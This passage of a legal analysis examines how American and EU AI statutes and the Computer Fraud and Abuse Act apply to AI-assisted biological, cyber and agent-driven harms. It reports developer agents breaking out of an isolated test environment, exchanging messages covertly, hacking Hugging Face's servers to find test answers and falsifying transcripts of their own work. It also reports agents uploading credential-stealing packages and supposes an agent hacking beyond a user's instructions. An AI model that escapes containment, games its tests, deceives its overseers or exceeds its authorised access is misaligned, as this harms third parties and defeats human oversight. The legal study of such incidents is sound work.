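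These deaths would almost certainly fall outside SB 53, because nobody created or released a weapon. The statute does not define "weapon", but federal criminal law on biological weapons exempts genuine research and other peaceful purposes, and a court would probably follow that approach. The model also did not escape control or commit any of the named crimes. The result is the same under the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, and if the laboratory belonged to the federal government, the exclusion for the government's lawful activity would be another obstacle. The ARCH Act, the model bill for the states, does not require a weapon but does require 100 deaths. The families could still sue the university for negligence, and perhaps the developer.

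The case is harder if a thief steals the pathogen from the laboratory and releases it deliberately. The pathogen is then a weapon, but it was not one when the model helped to create it. A developer would argue that SB 53's phrase does not apply because the model assisted only with research. Under SB 3444, the harm resulted from the "use" of a weapon, and the question would be whether the model materially enabled it. SB 3444's wider wording would let the developer claim that bill's protection from liability.

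A developer can use much the same tests for both cases, because a model's ability to help with a dangerous pathogen does not depend on the user's motive. Mistakes in containment advice require different tests. A safety plan that covers only the statutory category could omit these mistakes, even though legitimate scientists are the people most likely to follow the advice.

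## Cyberattacks by people and by AI agents

Almost every step of a cyberattack happens on a computer, unlike making a biological weapon, which still requires laboratory work by hand. A model can therefore help with any part of a cyberattack or carry out the whole attack alone. Whether a statute applies often depends on how much of the work the model did.

### Three ways a model can be involved

A person may use a model as a tool in a cyberattack. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, described attackers who had used a model to guide them into a water utility's control network. *US Senators Push AI Agent Liability Bill* (Yeh, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, says the attack involved more than 2,800 attempts on login credentials.

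An agent may also exceed the instructions of an honest user. If a shopkeeper asks an agent to find out what a rival pays its suppliers, the agent might break into the rival's accounts because that is the quickest way. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that such an agent need not be malicious, since it may only be pursuing its goal by methods nobody authorized.

A developer's own agent may also attack a third party during testing. The Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed such incidents.

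A person who uses a model as a tool for a cyberattack can be blamed for the crime. If an agent exceeds its instructions and carries out an attack nobody wanted, the user and the developer can each blame the other. A developer whose agent attacks someone during a test cannot blame anyone else, because it set the task, ran the agent and chose the safeguards.

### An attacker who stays in charge

SB 53, California's enacted law, covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This condition excludes most human-directed misuse.

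Suppose two criminals use the same model to shut down the computers of two hospital chains, and 60 patients die in each attack. The first criminal asks the model for advice and code, checks each answer and runs the code himself. The second gives the name of the hospital chain to an agent, which carries out the attack without supervision. SB 53's cyberattack route covers the second attack but probably not the first.

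I doubt that a court would accept the reply a regulator could make, that a criminal's supervision is not "meaningful" because oversight is meant to prevent harm. "Intervention" and "supervision" are neutral words and describe a criminal directing an attack quite well. In the supervised attack, it is also mostly the criminal, not the model, who engages in the conduct.

The gap is narrower than this example suggests, because SB 53 is mainly a law about planning. A developer has to consider everyone who might use its model, and if the model can attack a hospital on its own, some criminals will let it do so. The definition still misses a model that makes a skilled attacker far more effective but cannot work unsupervised. The same wording would be much worse in a compensation law, because families would have to prove how closely an unidentified attacker, possibly in another country, had supervised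 the model.

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, went further in one respect. It would have covered a model that conducted a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or provided "precise instructions" for one, even if a human directed the whole attack. General advice about how hackers work would not have qualified. It is less clear whether malicious code would have qualified. A program is a set of instructions, but a developer might have argued that the bill meant instructions to a person, not to a computer.

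The pending federal FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to its weapons route, which has no condition about human oversight. The developer's model must have given help that is "not publicly available" in developing or releasing the weapon. Much hacking advice and many attack tools are freely available, but a newly discovered flaw in widely used software is not public until someone publishes it. This wording therefore best fits the most capable models. It poorly fits some kinds of help, such as writing an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password, because an email is hard to describe as a weapon.

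The table assumes that each attack causes enough harm to pass the statute's threshold.

| Situation | SB 53 (California, enacted) | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | FRONTIER Act (federal, pending bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person uses the model's help and directs the attack | Probably not | Yes, if the model gave precise instructions and the target was critical infrastructure | Yes, if the model gave non-public help with a cyber weapon |
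| An agent exceeds an honest user's instructions | Yes, if no human meaningfully supervised it | Yes, if the target was critical infrastructure; otherwise if oversight was limited and a person would have committed a crime | As in SB 53 |
| A developer's own agent attacks during a test | Yes, as an unsupervised cyberattack or an evasion of control | As above | As in SB 53 |

Even when nobody is directing an agent, the developer may be monitoring it. At the September hearing, Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that agents work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). A cyberattack falls outside SB 53's definition only if there was *human* oversight. If a person looks only at a monitoring system's alerts, a court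 would have to decide whether that counts as meaningful oversight, and the answer may depend on whether the person could have stopped the agent in time.

### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented attack by a developer's own agents took place in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. Without any human telling them to, its agents got out of an environment designed to isolate them from the internet and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to problems in the test.

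METR (2026) investigated the incident together with Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained what OpenAI calls limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and disclosed its involvement the next day. Nobody died, and neither company has reported a loss close to $1 billion.

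### Which American definitions the breach meets

None of the American texts compared here would treat the breach as a completed disaster, because it falls far below the thresholds in SB 53, SB 1047 and the ARCH Act, the model bill. The ARCH Act also has a separate rule for critical infrastructure, but it probably doesn't cover Hugging Face.

The breach could still reveal a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because an agent that can break into a technology company's servers might also break into a hospital's. A large developer has to plan for that risk. But SB 53 does not give the state automatic notice of such a discovery, and the breach is not a reportable loss of control because nobody was hurt.

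The category for models that deceive their developers is the most promising alternative. The Institute for Law & AI notes that some agents falsified the transcripts of their own work, which looks like deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception, so the exclusion for tests of deception probably does not apply. The deception must also have demonstrated a material increase in the risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, which the Institute says a developer cannot judge with confidence.

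SB 53's incident rules also may not cover the main model in the breach, an internal research model, because they apply only to frontier models. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its released models, but no public figure shows whether its training used more than 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model. The institute recommends that California require reports about any general-purpose model that a frontier developer owns, and that an autonomous cyberattack count as a reportable incident whether or not it hurts anyone. Executive Order N-9-26 has already directed California officials to recommend an updated definition that would cover incidents like this one.

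SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have applied to the breach more easily. Both treated autonomous behavior by a model that a user had not requested as a safety incident if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A developer would still have had to assess that risk, but neither text required an injury or deception. The FRONTIER Act has the simplest rule for this case because it covers loss of control without requiring injury.

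However, SB 1047's ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm would probably not have helped, because it made an exception for training and "reasonable evaluation". Some exception of this kind is necessary, since regulators want developers to find out what a dangerous model can do. In a case like Hugging Face, the parties would have disputed whether an evaluation was reasonable when the agents could reach the internet.

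### The European definition

OpenAI reported the breach to the European AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI finds it quite uncertain whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to do so.

The Act's definition of a "serious incident" dates from when the draft law covered only AI systems built for a particular purpose. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared but did not adapt the definition.

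Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, the company is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public evidence of a serious breach of fundamental rights. That leaves "serious harm to property". In guidance on AI systems, property appears to mean physical objects, and the breach damaged none. On that reading, a copied database would not count, however valuable.

The European Commission fills the gap by interpretation. Its guidelines for general-purpose models, which are separate from the draft incident guidance for AI systems, include serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". Their examples are cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters, which means copying the model out of a secure environment. The word "self" implies that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI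 has signed, also asks companies to report if their model's involvement led directly or indirectly to a serious cybersecurity breach.

This reading fits the rule's purpose of keeping regulators informed about dangerous models, but its legal basis is weak. Neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court, and a developer unwilling to report could argue that the Commission has added a new kind of incident to a closed list.

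Another difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the internal model that led the attack. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on July 9, while the incident was under way. The institute argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, and that a report then also had to describe the internal model's part. If only the internal model had been involved, the duty to report would have been much more doubtful.

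This uncertainty has practical effects. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software library, and some of them tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident to the AI Office.

| Text and status | Category | Does the Hugging Face breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, enacted) | Critical safety incident | Only if the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk |
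| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | Safety incident | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act (federal, pending bill) | Reportable incident | Probably, as loss of control |
| ARCH Act (model bill) | Catastrophic harm | No |
| EU AI Act (enacted) | Serious incident | Doubtful on the Act's wording; yes on the Commission's reading |

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Whether or not the breach meets a special definition, breaking into someone else's computer is normally a crime. The main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, set out the offenses most relevant to AI:

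- intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information;
- accessing a computer with intent to defraud;
- knowingly sending code and intentionally causing damage with it;
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and, as a result, recklessly causing damage.

A person who uses a model to hack can commit any of these offenses, just as someone using ordinary software can. An executive order of June 2026 told the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer" (Mondaq's *AI Authentication Management*). The company that made the model could be guilty as an accomplice, but American law generally requires an accomplice to intend to help with the crime, and knowing that some customers will misuse a product is not enough.

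Intent is the main obstacle in the Hugging Face case as well. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. No one at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers or known at the time that they were doing so. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, said he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present statute (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

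Cohen and colleagues see a possible way around this in the offense of recklessly causing damage. A company that switches off a model's safeguards, tells it to find security flaws and leaves it some connection to the internet may be ignoring a known risk, which is plausibly reckless. But "recklessly" applies only to the damage, and a prosecutor must still prove that the defendant accessed the computer *intentionally*.

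The two cases they cite do not remove that difficulty. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a graduate student released a program that copied itself across the early internet and did far more damage than he expected. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the carmaker sent out a software update that allegedly damaged customers' vehicles. Both cases suggest that a defendant can violate the CFAA without wanting to cause damage. But Morris and Porsche deliberately sent their software into other people's computers and cars, while OpenAI was trying, with little success, to keep its agents contained.

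Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made the contrary case at the September hearing. He said that reports about the incident would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". While planning the attack, some agents wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized". If an employee had written this, it would be strong evidence of guilt, and a company can be guilty of crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work. But corporate guilt normally depends on the intent of particular employees, and the law does not recognize software as having intent (Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*).

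The same substitution works less well for Anthropic. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), Anthropic told its models in some instructions that they were inside a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. An employee who honestly believed they were working in a simulation would not have intended to enter anyone's computer without permission.

Courts must also decide who "accessed" the computer. On August 4, 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states considered Amazon's attempt to stop Perplexity, an AI company, from letting customers use a shopping agent on Amazon's website. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court thought Amazon was unlikely to win because the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing the site. The court relied partly on the agent's inability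 to "operate wholly independently" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026)), so the decision may not extend to an agent that chooses its own targets.

If it did extend that far, nobody in the shopkeeper's case would have committed the crime, even though a serious break-in had taken place. The shopkeeper would have accessed the rival's accounts, but not intentionally, and the developer would not have accessed them at all. This decision would not help OpenAI much, because there is no outside customer in a developer's own test.

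A victim can also sue under the CFAA, but only over a violation of the statute, which raises the same questions about intent. The civil provision bars claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. A hospital that sued a model's developer under the CFAA for careless safeguards would have to explain why this bar did not apply. It could bring an ordinary negligence claim instead.

Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that prosecutors should test the CFAA against these incidents, but that Congress should also amend it to cover developers and deployers who recklessly cause unauthorized access through AI agents. A bill to do something similar appeared two weeks before his article.

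### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, the day after Hawley chaired the hearing. The bill had not passed by November 9, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). It will lapse in early January unless Congress acts first.

The bill would extend the CFAA to two groups. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, describes them as operators that knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss, and developers that knew or had reason to know their agent could hack but failed to implement reasonable safeguards against it. Both could face criminal charges and civil claims, and the U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop them. None of the summaries mentions a minimum loss, so a single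 small company could be a victim under the bill.

The standard for operators could be strict or lenient, depending on which words "knowingly" and "recklessly" modify. On MeriTalk's summary, an operator might only have to know that it is running an agent, which the shopkeeper does. If "recklessly" then describes the agent's behavior, the shopkeeper could be guilty without having suspected anything. In Yeh's summary, the operator must know that its agent will cause damage recklessly, so the shopkeeper would be innocent. Hawley's outline speaks of users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way" (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). This version is the most sensible of the three because it depends on a person's state of mind, and courts have long experience of deciding whether a person was reckless.

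The bill would make a larger difference to developers. A prosecutor would no longer have to show that anyone at the company intended a break-in, only that the company should have realized what its agent could do and took too little care. If a criminal used an agent to attack a hospital, the developer could be guilty as well as the criminal.

This is a low standard for a crime, since American law rarely imprisons people for failing to notice a risk they should have noticed. Murphy has said that the bill would make the heads of big AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time". Congress could keep the duty but reserve imprisonment for executives who knew about the danger. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* proposes another option, an offense of failing to prevent harm, modeled on British laws on bribery, tax evasion and fraud. A company would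 commit the offense if the harm occurred, unless it could show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent it. Prosecutors would not have to fit the behavior of software into the definition of an existing crime.

Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes by the provider's AI. Such a clause can determine whether the provider or the shopkeeper bears the cost, but it does not bind the rival whose accounts the agent broke into, because the rival never agreed to it.

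### What a developer has reason to know

Congress could not apply a new criminal statute to the July breach because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. The breach still shows what evidence a court would look for in a later case.

OpenAI knew its agents might be able to hack, because it was testing that ability. It also had warnings that they were getting around their restrictions. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). OpenAI repaired the affected system in early July and resumed testing.

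OpenAI says the managers who handled the July repairs did not know how significant the messages were. That explanation would help against a charge that requires one person to have known everything. It would help much less under a "reason to know" standard, because a careful company makes sure warnings reach the people who need them.

It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were reasonable. To measure a model's full capabilities, a tester has to turn off the training and filters that make it refuse. But the tester can still keep strong controls around the model, such as a sealed network and a separate system that watches for attacks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails in the company's public products would have detected the agents' conduct as unsafe. A prosecutor would want to know why a test of hacking skill had weaker monitoring than a public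 chatbot. OpenAI might answer that nobody had seen agents collaborate in this way before. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence and AI agents, argues that courts should not accept such an answer too readily, because a harm can be predictable even when the exact path to it is new.

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its safety policy. Under the policy's April 2025 version, a model reached this level if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Future claimants could also cite this announcement as evidence, which would make it hard for OpenAI to claim that it had no reason to know of Astra's hacking capability.

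The designation cannot show what OpenAI knew in July, because it came after the Hugging Face breach and concerns a different model. It also covers only what a model can do. The July incident is better evidence of whether a model will do it unprompted. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Johnson that the first company to suffer such an incident could claim ignorance, but that nobody could after the second, third or fourth.

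A rule that relied only on a company's own announcements would discourage honest testing, because a developer that never looked for dangerous abilities would have nothing to announce. A "had reason to know" standard partly avoids this problem. A developer that chose not to test its model could still be liable, because competitors' results from similarly powerful models would have given it reason to expect dangerous abilities.

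### Whether the attacker alone should answer

Kash Patel, the FBI director, told Congress in September that his bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said the authorities should not punish people for lawful work that a criminal later took and altered. RedState, a conservative news site, made the same objection to Hawley's plan, comparing it to holding a carmaker liable when robbers use its car to get away. It also argued that heavy penalties would slow American companies in competing with China. Several Republican senators at the hearing also stressed that competition, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

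The objection is strongest when a skilled criminal uses a general-purpose model as one tool among many. The criminal decided to attack, and the model may have contributed little that an ordinary search would not. The objection is also strong when a criminal has downloaded and altered an open-weight model, because the developer no longer controls it. Patel seems to have had this case in mind.

The comparison with a car fits less well when the developer runs the model on its own servers. A carmaker cannot see that a robbery is under way or stop the robber's car from starting, while a developer can often detect an attack and cut off the user. A duty of reasonable safeguards would require the developer to use that control, but would not make it liable for every crime that a good system fails to stop. Strict liability, which Ohm proposed at the hearing, would go further, and the objection applies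 to it more strongly.

The principle that the person who commits an act should answer for it does not protect a developer whose own agent is the attacker. No criminal took OpenAI's model and changed it, so the only candidates for responsibility are the company that ran the agents and the agents themselves, which cannot pay damages or go to prison. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti compared the situation to keeping a tiger in an unlocked cage, where the owner did not want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could.

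## Tracing the harm back to the developer

When a developer's own agents attack someone, the harm traces directly to the developer. In most other cases, someone else comes between the developer and the harm, such as a criminal, a customer or another company that has altered the model. The claimant must then prove that the developer is still legally a cause of the harm. Some of the new statutes make this easier to prove than ordinary law does, and one made it harder.

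### But-for cause, proximate cause and crime

Suppose again that an attacker uses a frontier model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient is injured, and that the developer had known for months about a gap in the filter that blocks requests for malicious code. To prove but-for causation in negligence, the patient must show that the injury probably would not have happened if the developer had closed the gap. Showing that the injury would not have happened without the model is not enough, because the careless act was leaving the gap open rather than offering the model.

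The developer might argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a rival's model. If five companies sold models of similar ability and every court accepted this argument, none of the five would ever be liable. American courts relax the but-for test when two causes both operate and either alone would have done the damage, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. That exception does not clearly help the patient, because the rival's model played no part in the attack. A court would probably want evidence about this attacker, such as whether he had an account with a rival and whether the rival's filter would have stopped him. A developer whose model is well ahead of the others would find the argument hard to make.

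The patient must also prove proximate cause, and the main obstacle is the attacker's crime. Judges once tended to treat a deliberate crime as breaking the link between an earlier careless act and the harm. Most American courts now hold the careless party responsible if the crime was one of the dangers that made its conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves the front door lock broken for months may have to compensate a tenant attacked by an intruder, because the lock was there to keep intruders out.

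This rule suits claims about missing safeguards, because a filter against malicious code exists to stop criminals. A developer would struggle to call an attack on a hospital unforeseeable if its published safety plan discusses such attacks. But some harm would still be too remote, such as an attack by a second criminal who was inspired by news of the first but never used the model.

### Looser and tighter statutory links

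Most of the statutes and bills use a phrase other than plain "caused" to connect the developer to the harm. Some add a test for harm that another person inflicts.

| Text and status | Required link | Further test if another person inflicts the harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, enacted) and amended RAISE Act (New York, enacted) | The developer's activity will "materially contribute" | None |
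| RAISE Act, early draft | The developer's activity "caused or materially enabled" the harm | The activity made the harm "substantially easier or more likely" |
| RAISE Act, original version (signed, then replaced) | As in the early draft | The activity was a substantial factor, the person's conduct was foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm |
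| SB 3444 (Illinois, bill) | The model "caused or materially enabled" the harm | None |
| ARCH Act (model bill) | The model "caused" the harm | None |

SB 53 does not define "materially contribute". English courts have used a similar phrase since *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), in which a steelworker fell ill after breathing dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. He won because the dust from that source had contributed more than negligibly to his illness, even though he could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without it. If SB 53 is read the same way, a model can contribute materially to a disaster that might have happened anyway.

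A California judge might prefer the state's own "substantial factor" test for negligence. The standard jury instruction on that test lets a judge add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The difference would matter greatly in a compensation law, but in SB 53 the phrase mainly guides developers in forecasting risks.

"Materially enabled" is probably a stricter standard than contribution. If a model saves a skilled chemist three weeks' work on a weapon he could have made without it, the model has arguably contributed to the attack but has not enabled it.

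The original RAISE Act's further test was the narrowest. Under the New York State Senate text, a harm counted only if the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it through a different design, better security or a better safety protocol. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts the test with California's broader standard, but its summary reverses this condition, requiring that the harm could *not* reasonably have been prevented.

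New York's test became harder to meet between the early draft and the version it passed. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a mass poisoning from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 400. The attack is now two and a half times as likely, which should satisfy the early draft. But the passed version used the phrase "probable consequence," and an attack with a yearly chance of 1 in 400 is not probable in the everyday sense. The attorney general would have had to persuade a court that "probable" meant the kind of result one could expect from such a release, whatever its numerical probability.

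A loose link between the model and the harm can also help developers. Illinois's SB 3444 uses such a link to limit liability. A developer facing a lawsuit might therefore deny that it legally caused the deaths but argue, as a fallback, that its model materially enabled them. American defendants may generally plead such inconsistent arguments.

### Suppliers whose customers commit crimes

Courts have little experience with frontier models, but they have often decided whether a supplier is liable for its customers' crimes. Developers will probably rely on two recent decisions.

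*Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2023, arose from a 2017 attack in which a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that makes people who aid and abet terrorism pay damages. The family argued that the companies had knowingly let the Islamic State recruit and raise money on their platforms for years.

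The court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrong. Courts assess knowledge and assistance together, so a claimant with weak evidence of one needs stronger evidence of the other. The family had little evidence of either. It did not allege that anyone had used the platforms to plan the attack, and the companies had treated the group's members much like other users.

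In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor over guns that reached drug cartels. The Congressional Research Service explains that a 2005 federal statute bars most suits against the gun industry over criminal misuse. Mexico relied on an exception for harm proximately caused by a knowing violation of a law on gun sales, arguing that the manufacturers had aided illegal sales by dealers. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico had not identified a specific illegal sale the manufacturers had assisted, and that failing to control dealers was indifference rather than help. In an opinion excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Justice Kagan declined to treat a manufacturer as an accomplice of every independent retailer it fails to police.

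Both decisions concern accomplices, so neither settles a negligence claim against an AI developer. The hospital patient has to show only that the developer was careless, not that it knowingly helped the attacker. A developer could still cite *Taamneh* to argue that it has no duty to police its users, because the court remarked that the family had identified no duty requiring a platform to remove customers who used it for crime. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet* suggests that the ruling may also determine what aiding and abetting means under other statutes that do not define it.

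A model is also more closely involved in a crime than a platform is, because it composes the answer itself instead of passing on what users write. A log can connect that answer to one attack, which could supply the specific connection that was missing in both cases. The developer's knowledge would still be hard to prove, because a model usually serves all users on the same terms and no employee reads most conversations. The claim would be much stronger if the developer's monitoring had flagged a user for planning an attack and staff had left the account open.

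*Smith & Wesson* applies to AI developers even less well, since Mexico needed an accomplice theory only because Congress had barred ordinary claims. AI developers have no equivalent federal immunity, although SB 3444 would have given them some protection in Illinois. Even the gun industry's protection has limits, as the title of Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* emphasizes. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, families sued the rifle's manufacturer over advertising that they said promoted illegal violence. Connecticut's highest court allowed the claim, and the case settled for $73 million in 2022. A developer that advertised its model as willing to write malicious code might face a similar claim, based on its own marketing rather than on its customer's crime.

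The court also left proximate cause undecided, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* notes. The lower appeals court had decided that a third party's crime does not automatically break the causal chain under the gun statute, because the statute's exception would then never apply. The manufacturers had listed eight steps between their conduct and a crime in Mexico. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, there may be only two steps, the model's answer and the criminal's use of it.

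### Models that other people have changed

The causal chain gets longer when someone else alters the model. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards with far less computation than the original training. Suppose a small company downloads a frontier model, trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests and publishes the result. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, the altered model is probably still a frontier model, because the computation counted includes the original training run. But the small company is not a frontier developer, because it did not itself use more than 10^26 operations.

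SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A large developer that releases a model's parameters must therefore consider what others might turn the model into.

According to a state Assembly analysis, an early draft of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have counted a fine-tuned model as a covered model in its own right once the added computation passed a threshold that a new state body would set. Such a threshold makes sense when retraining adds abilities, but it works badly for the small company in the example, which made the model much more dangerous at very little cost.

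Customers also combine models with other software, such as a program that lets the model run commands on a computer. California and New York exclude harm from such a combination if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Illinois does too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The exclusion applies if a water plant's control program fails while a model is only drafting maintenance emails, but not if the model decided which valves to open.

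If someone steals a model's parameters and uses them in an attack, two crimes come between the developer's conduct and the victim's harm. Storing the parameters carelessly may still be a proximate cause of that harm, because theft is the danger that secure storage is meant to prevent. A claim would probably fail if a foreign intelligence service had defeated good security, since the developer would not have been careless.

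A company can train a cheaper model on a frontier model's answers, which is called distillation. The original RAISE Act treated the resulting model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. But the act imposed duties only on companies that had spent over $100 million training frontier models, so many companies that distilled models would have had none.

### The ARCH Act's chain of development

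The ARCH Act would make every frontier developer in a model's "chain of development" strictly liable. In Tsalidis's text, the chain includes the developer of the base model, any frontier developer that substantially fine-tuned it, and any that released its parameters. It excludes a developer whose part was so remote that no reasonable factfinder could call it a proximate cause. The chain also extends to models made by distillation, so a developer might have to pay for harm caused by a rival's unauthorized copy of its model.

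The act exempts independent businesses that use, host, resell or build on a model, along with universities and end users. The Future of Life Institute's point that customers can do little to test a model is true of a hospital that has bought a scheduling assistant, but not of the small company that deliberately removed the safeguards. That company would still be exempt, because only a company that has carried out a training run above 10^26 operations can be a frontier developer. The original developer would have to pay for the resulting disaster and could not use the act to recover anything from the small company. The victims or the developer would have to sue that company under other law.

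Under a special rule, a company that releases an open-weight model is strictly liable for all "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from the model, or from anything derived from it, for five years after release.

It is unclear whether the developer would be liable after that. A general clause in the bill makes developers strictly liable, without a time limit, for all catastrophic harm their models cause, and a victim in 2033 would rely on it. The developer would reply that the specific rule on open release overrides the general one, which is how courts often resolve such conflicts. The bill should specify which clause prevails.

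The main objection to the rule is that it would discourage open release. A company that has released a model cannot see who is using it, refuse a suspicious customer or repair the copies people have already downloaded. It also earns nothing directly from most users, so it cannot charge them for the risk. If large developers stopped releasing models, researchers and small businesses would lose systems they can inspect, adapt and run privately. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that critics similarly called SB 1047's shutdown requirement a barrier to open-source development.

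Supporters can reply that being unable to withdraw the model is a reason to hold the developer more responsible. A developer that hosts its own model can cut off an attacker or take the model offline, but one that releases the parameters permanently gives up both options. The decision to release is therefore its last chance to prevent the harm.

This reply is convincing for a model that gives new help with large-scale attacks, but weaker for one that only matches models already available to download, because keeping it private would prevent little harm. The but-for test would sometimes protect whoever released such a model, although proving what an attacker would otherwise have used could be expensive. Under strict liability, a developer would also be no less liable after a disaster for having tested how easily strangers could remove the safeguards. That testing would count under a negligence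 rule, but victims would then have to prove that it was inadequate.

### Blaming the model

A developer might also argue that the model itself was an intervening actor, like a human criminal. California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46), in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law has no minimum number of victims and is not limited to frontier models, so it would help someone suing over a single injury.

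The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It is narrow because defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments in September 2025 clarified which defenses and evidence remain available.

Suppose an agent told to reduce a company's cloud bill deletes another customer's data. Under AB 316, the agent's developer cannot avoid liability by arguing that the agent made its own decision. It can still argue that no careful developer would have predicted the behavior. The jury could hear much the same evidence for either argument, but if the developer should have predicted the behavior, the agent's independence is no defense. The customer who lost the data must still prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss.

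The ARCH Act's ban is wider, since it also covers arguments that the model behaved unexpectedly. Foreseeability would still matter for open-weight models, because the special rule for them covers only reasonably foreseeable harm. The original RAISE Act had no such ban. It preserved a large developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible, and a developer might have tried to argue that its model's autonomy was such a factor.

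### Dividing the bill

If several companies are responsible for the same harm, a court has to divide the cost among them. Suppose victims win a $2 billion judgment under the ARCH Act against the company that trained a model and another frontier developer that later fine-tuned it. The court assigns 70 percent of the responsibility ($1.4 billion) to the original developer and 30 percent ($600 million) to the fine-tuner, but the fine-tuner can pay only $100 million.

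The bill makes liability joint and several, so the victims can collect the whole $2 billion from either company. A company that pays more than its share can seek contribution from the other, but it cannot recover money the other does not have. The original developer therefore pays $1.9 billion, which is $500 million more than its share. Under several liability, each company would owe only its own share, and the victims would be $500 million short.

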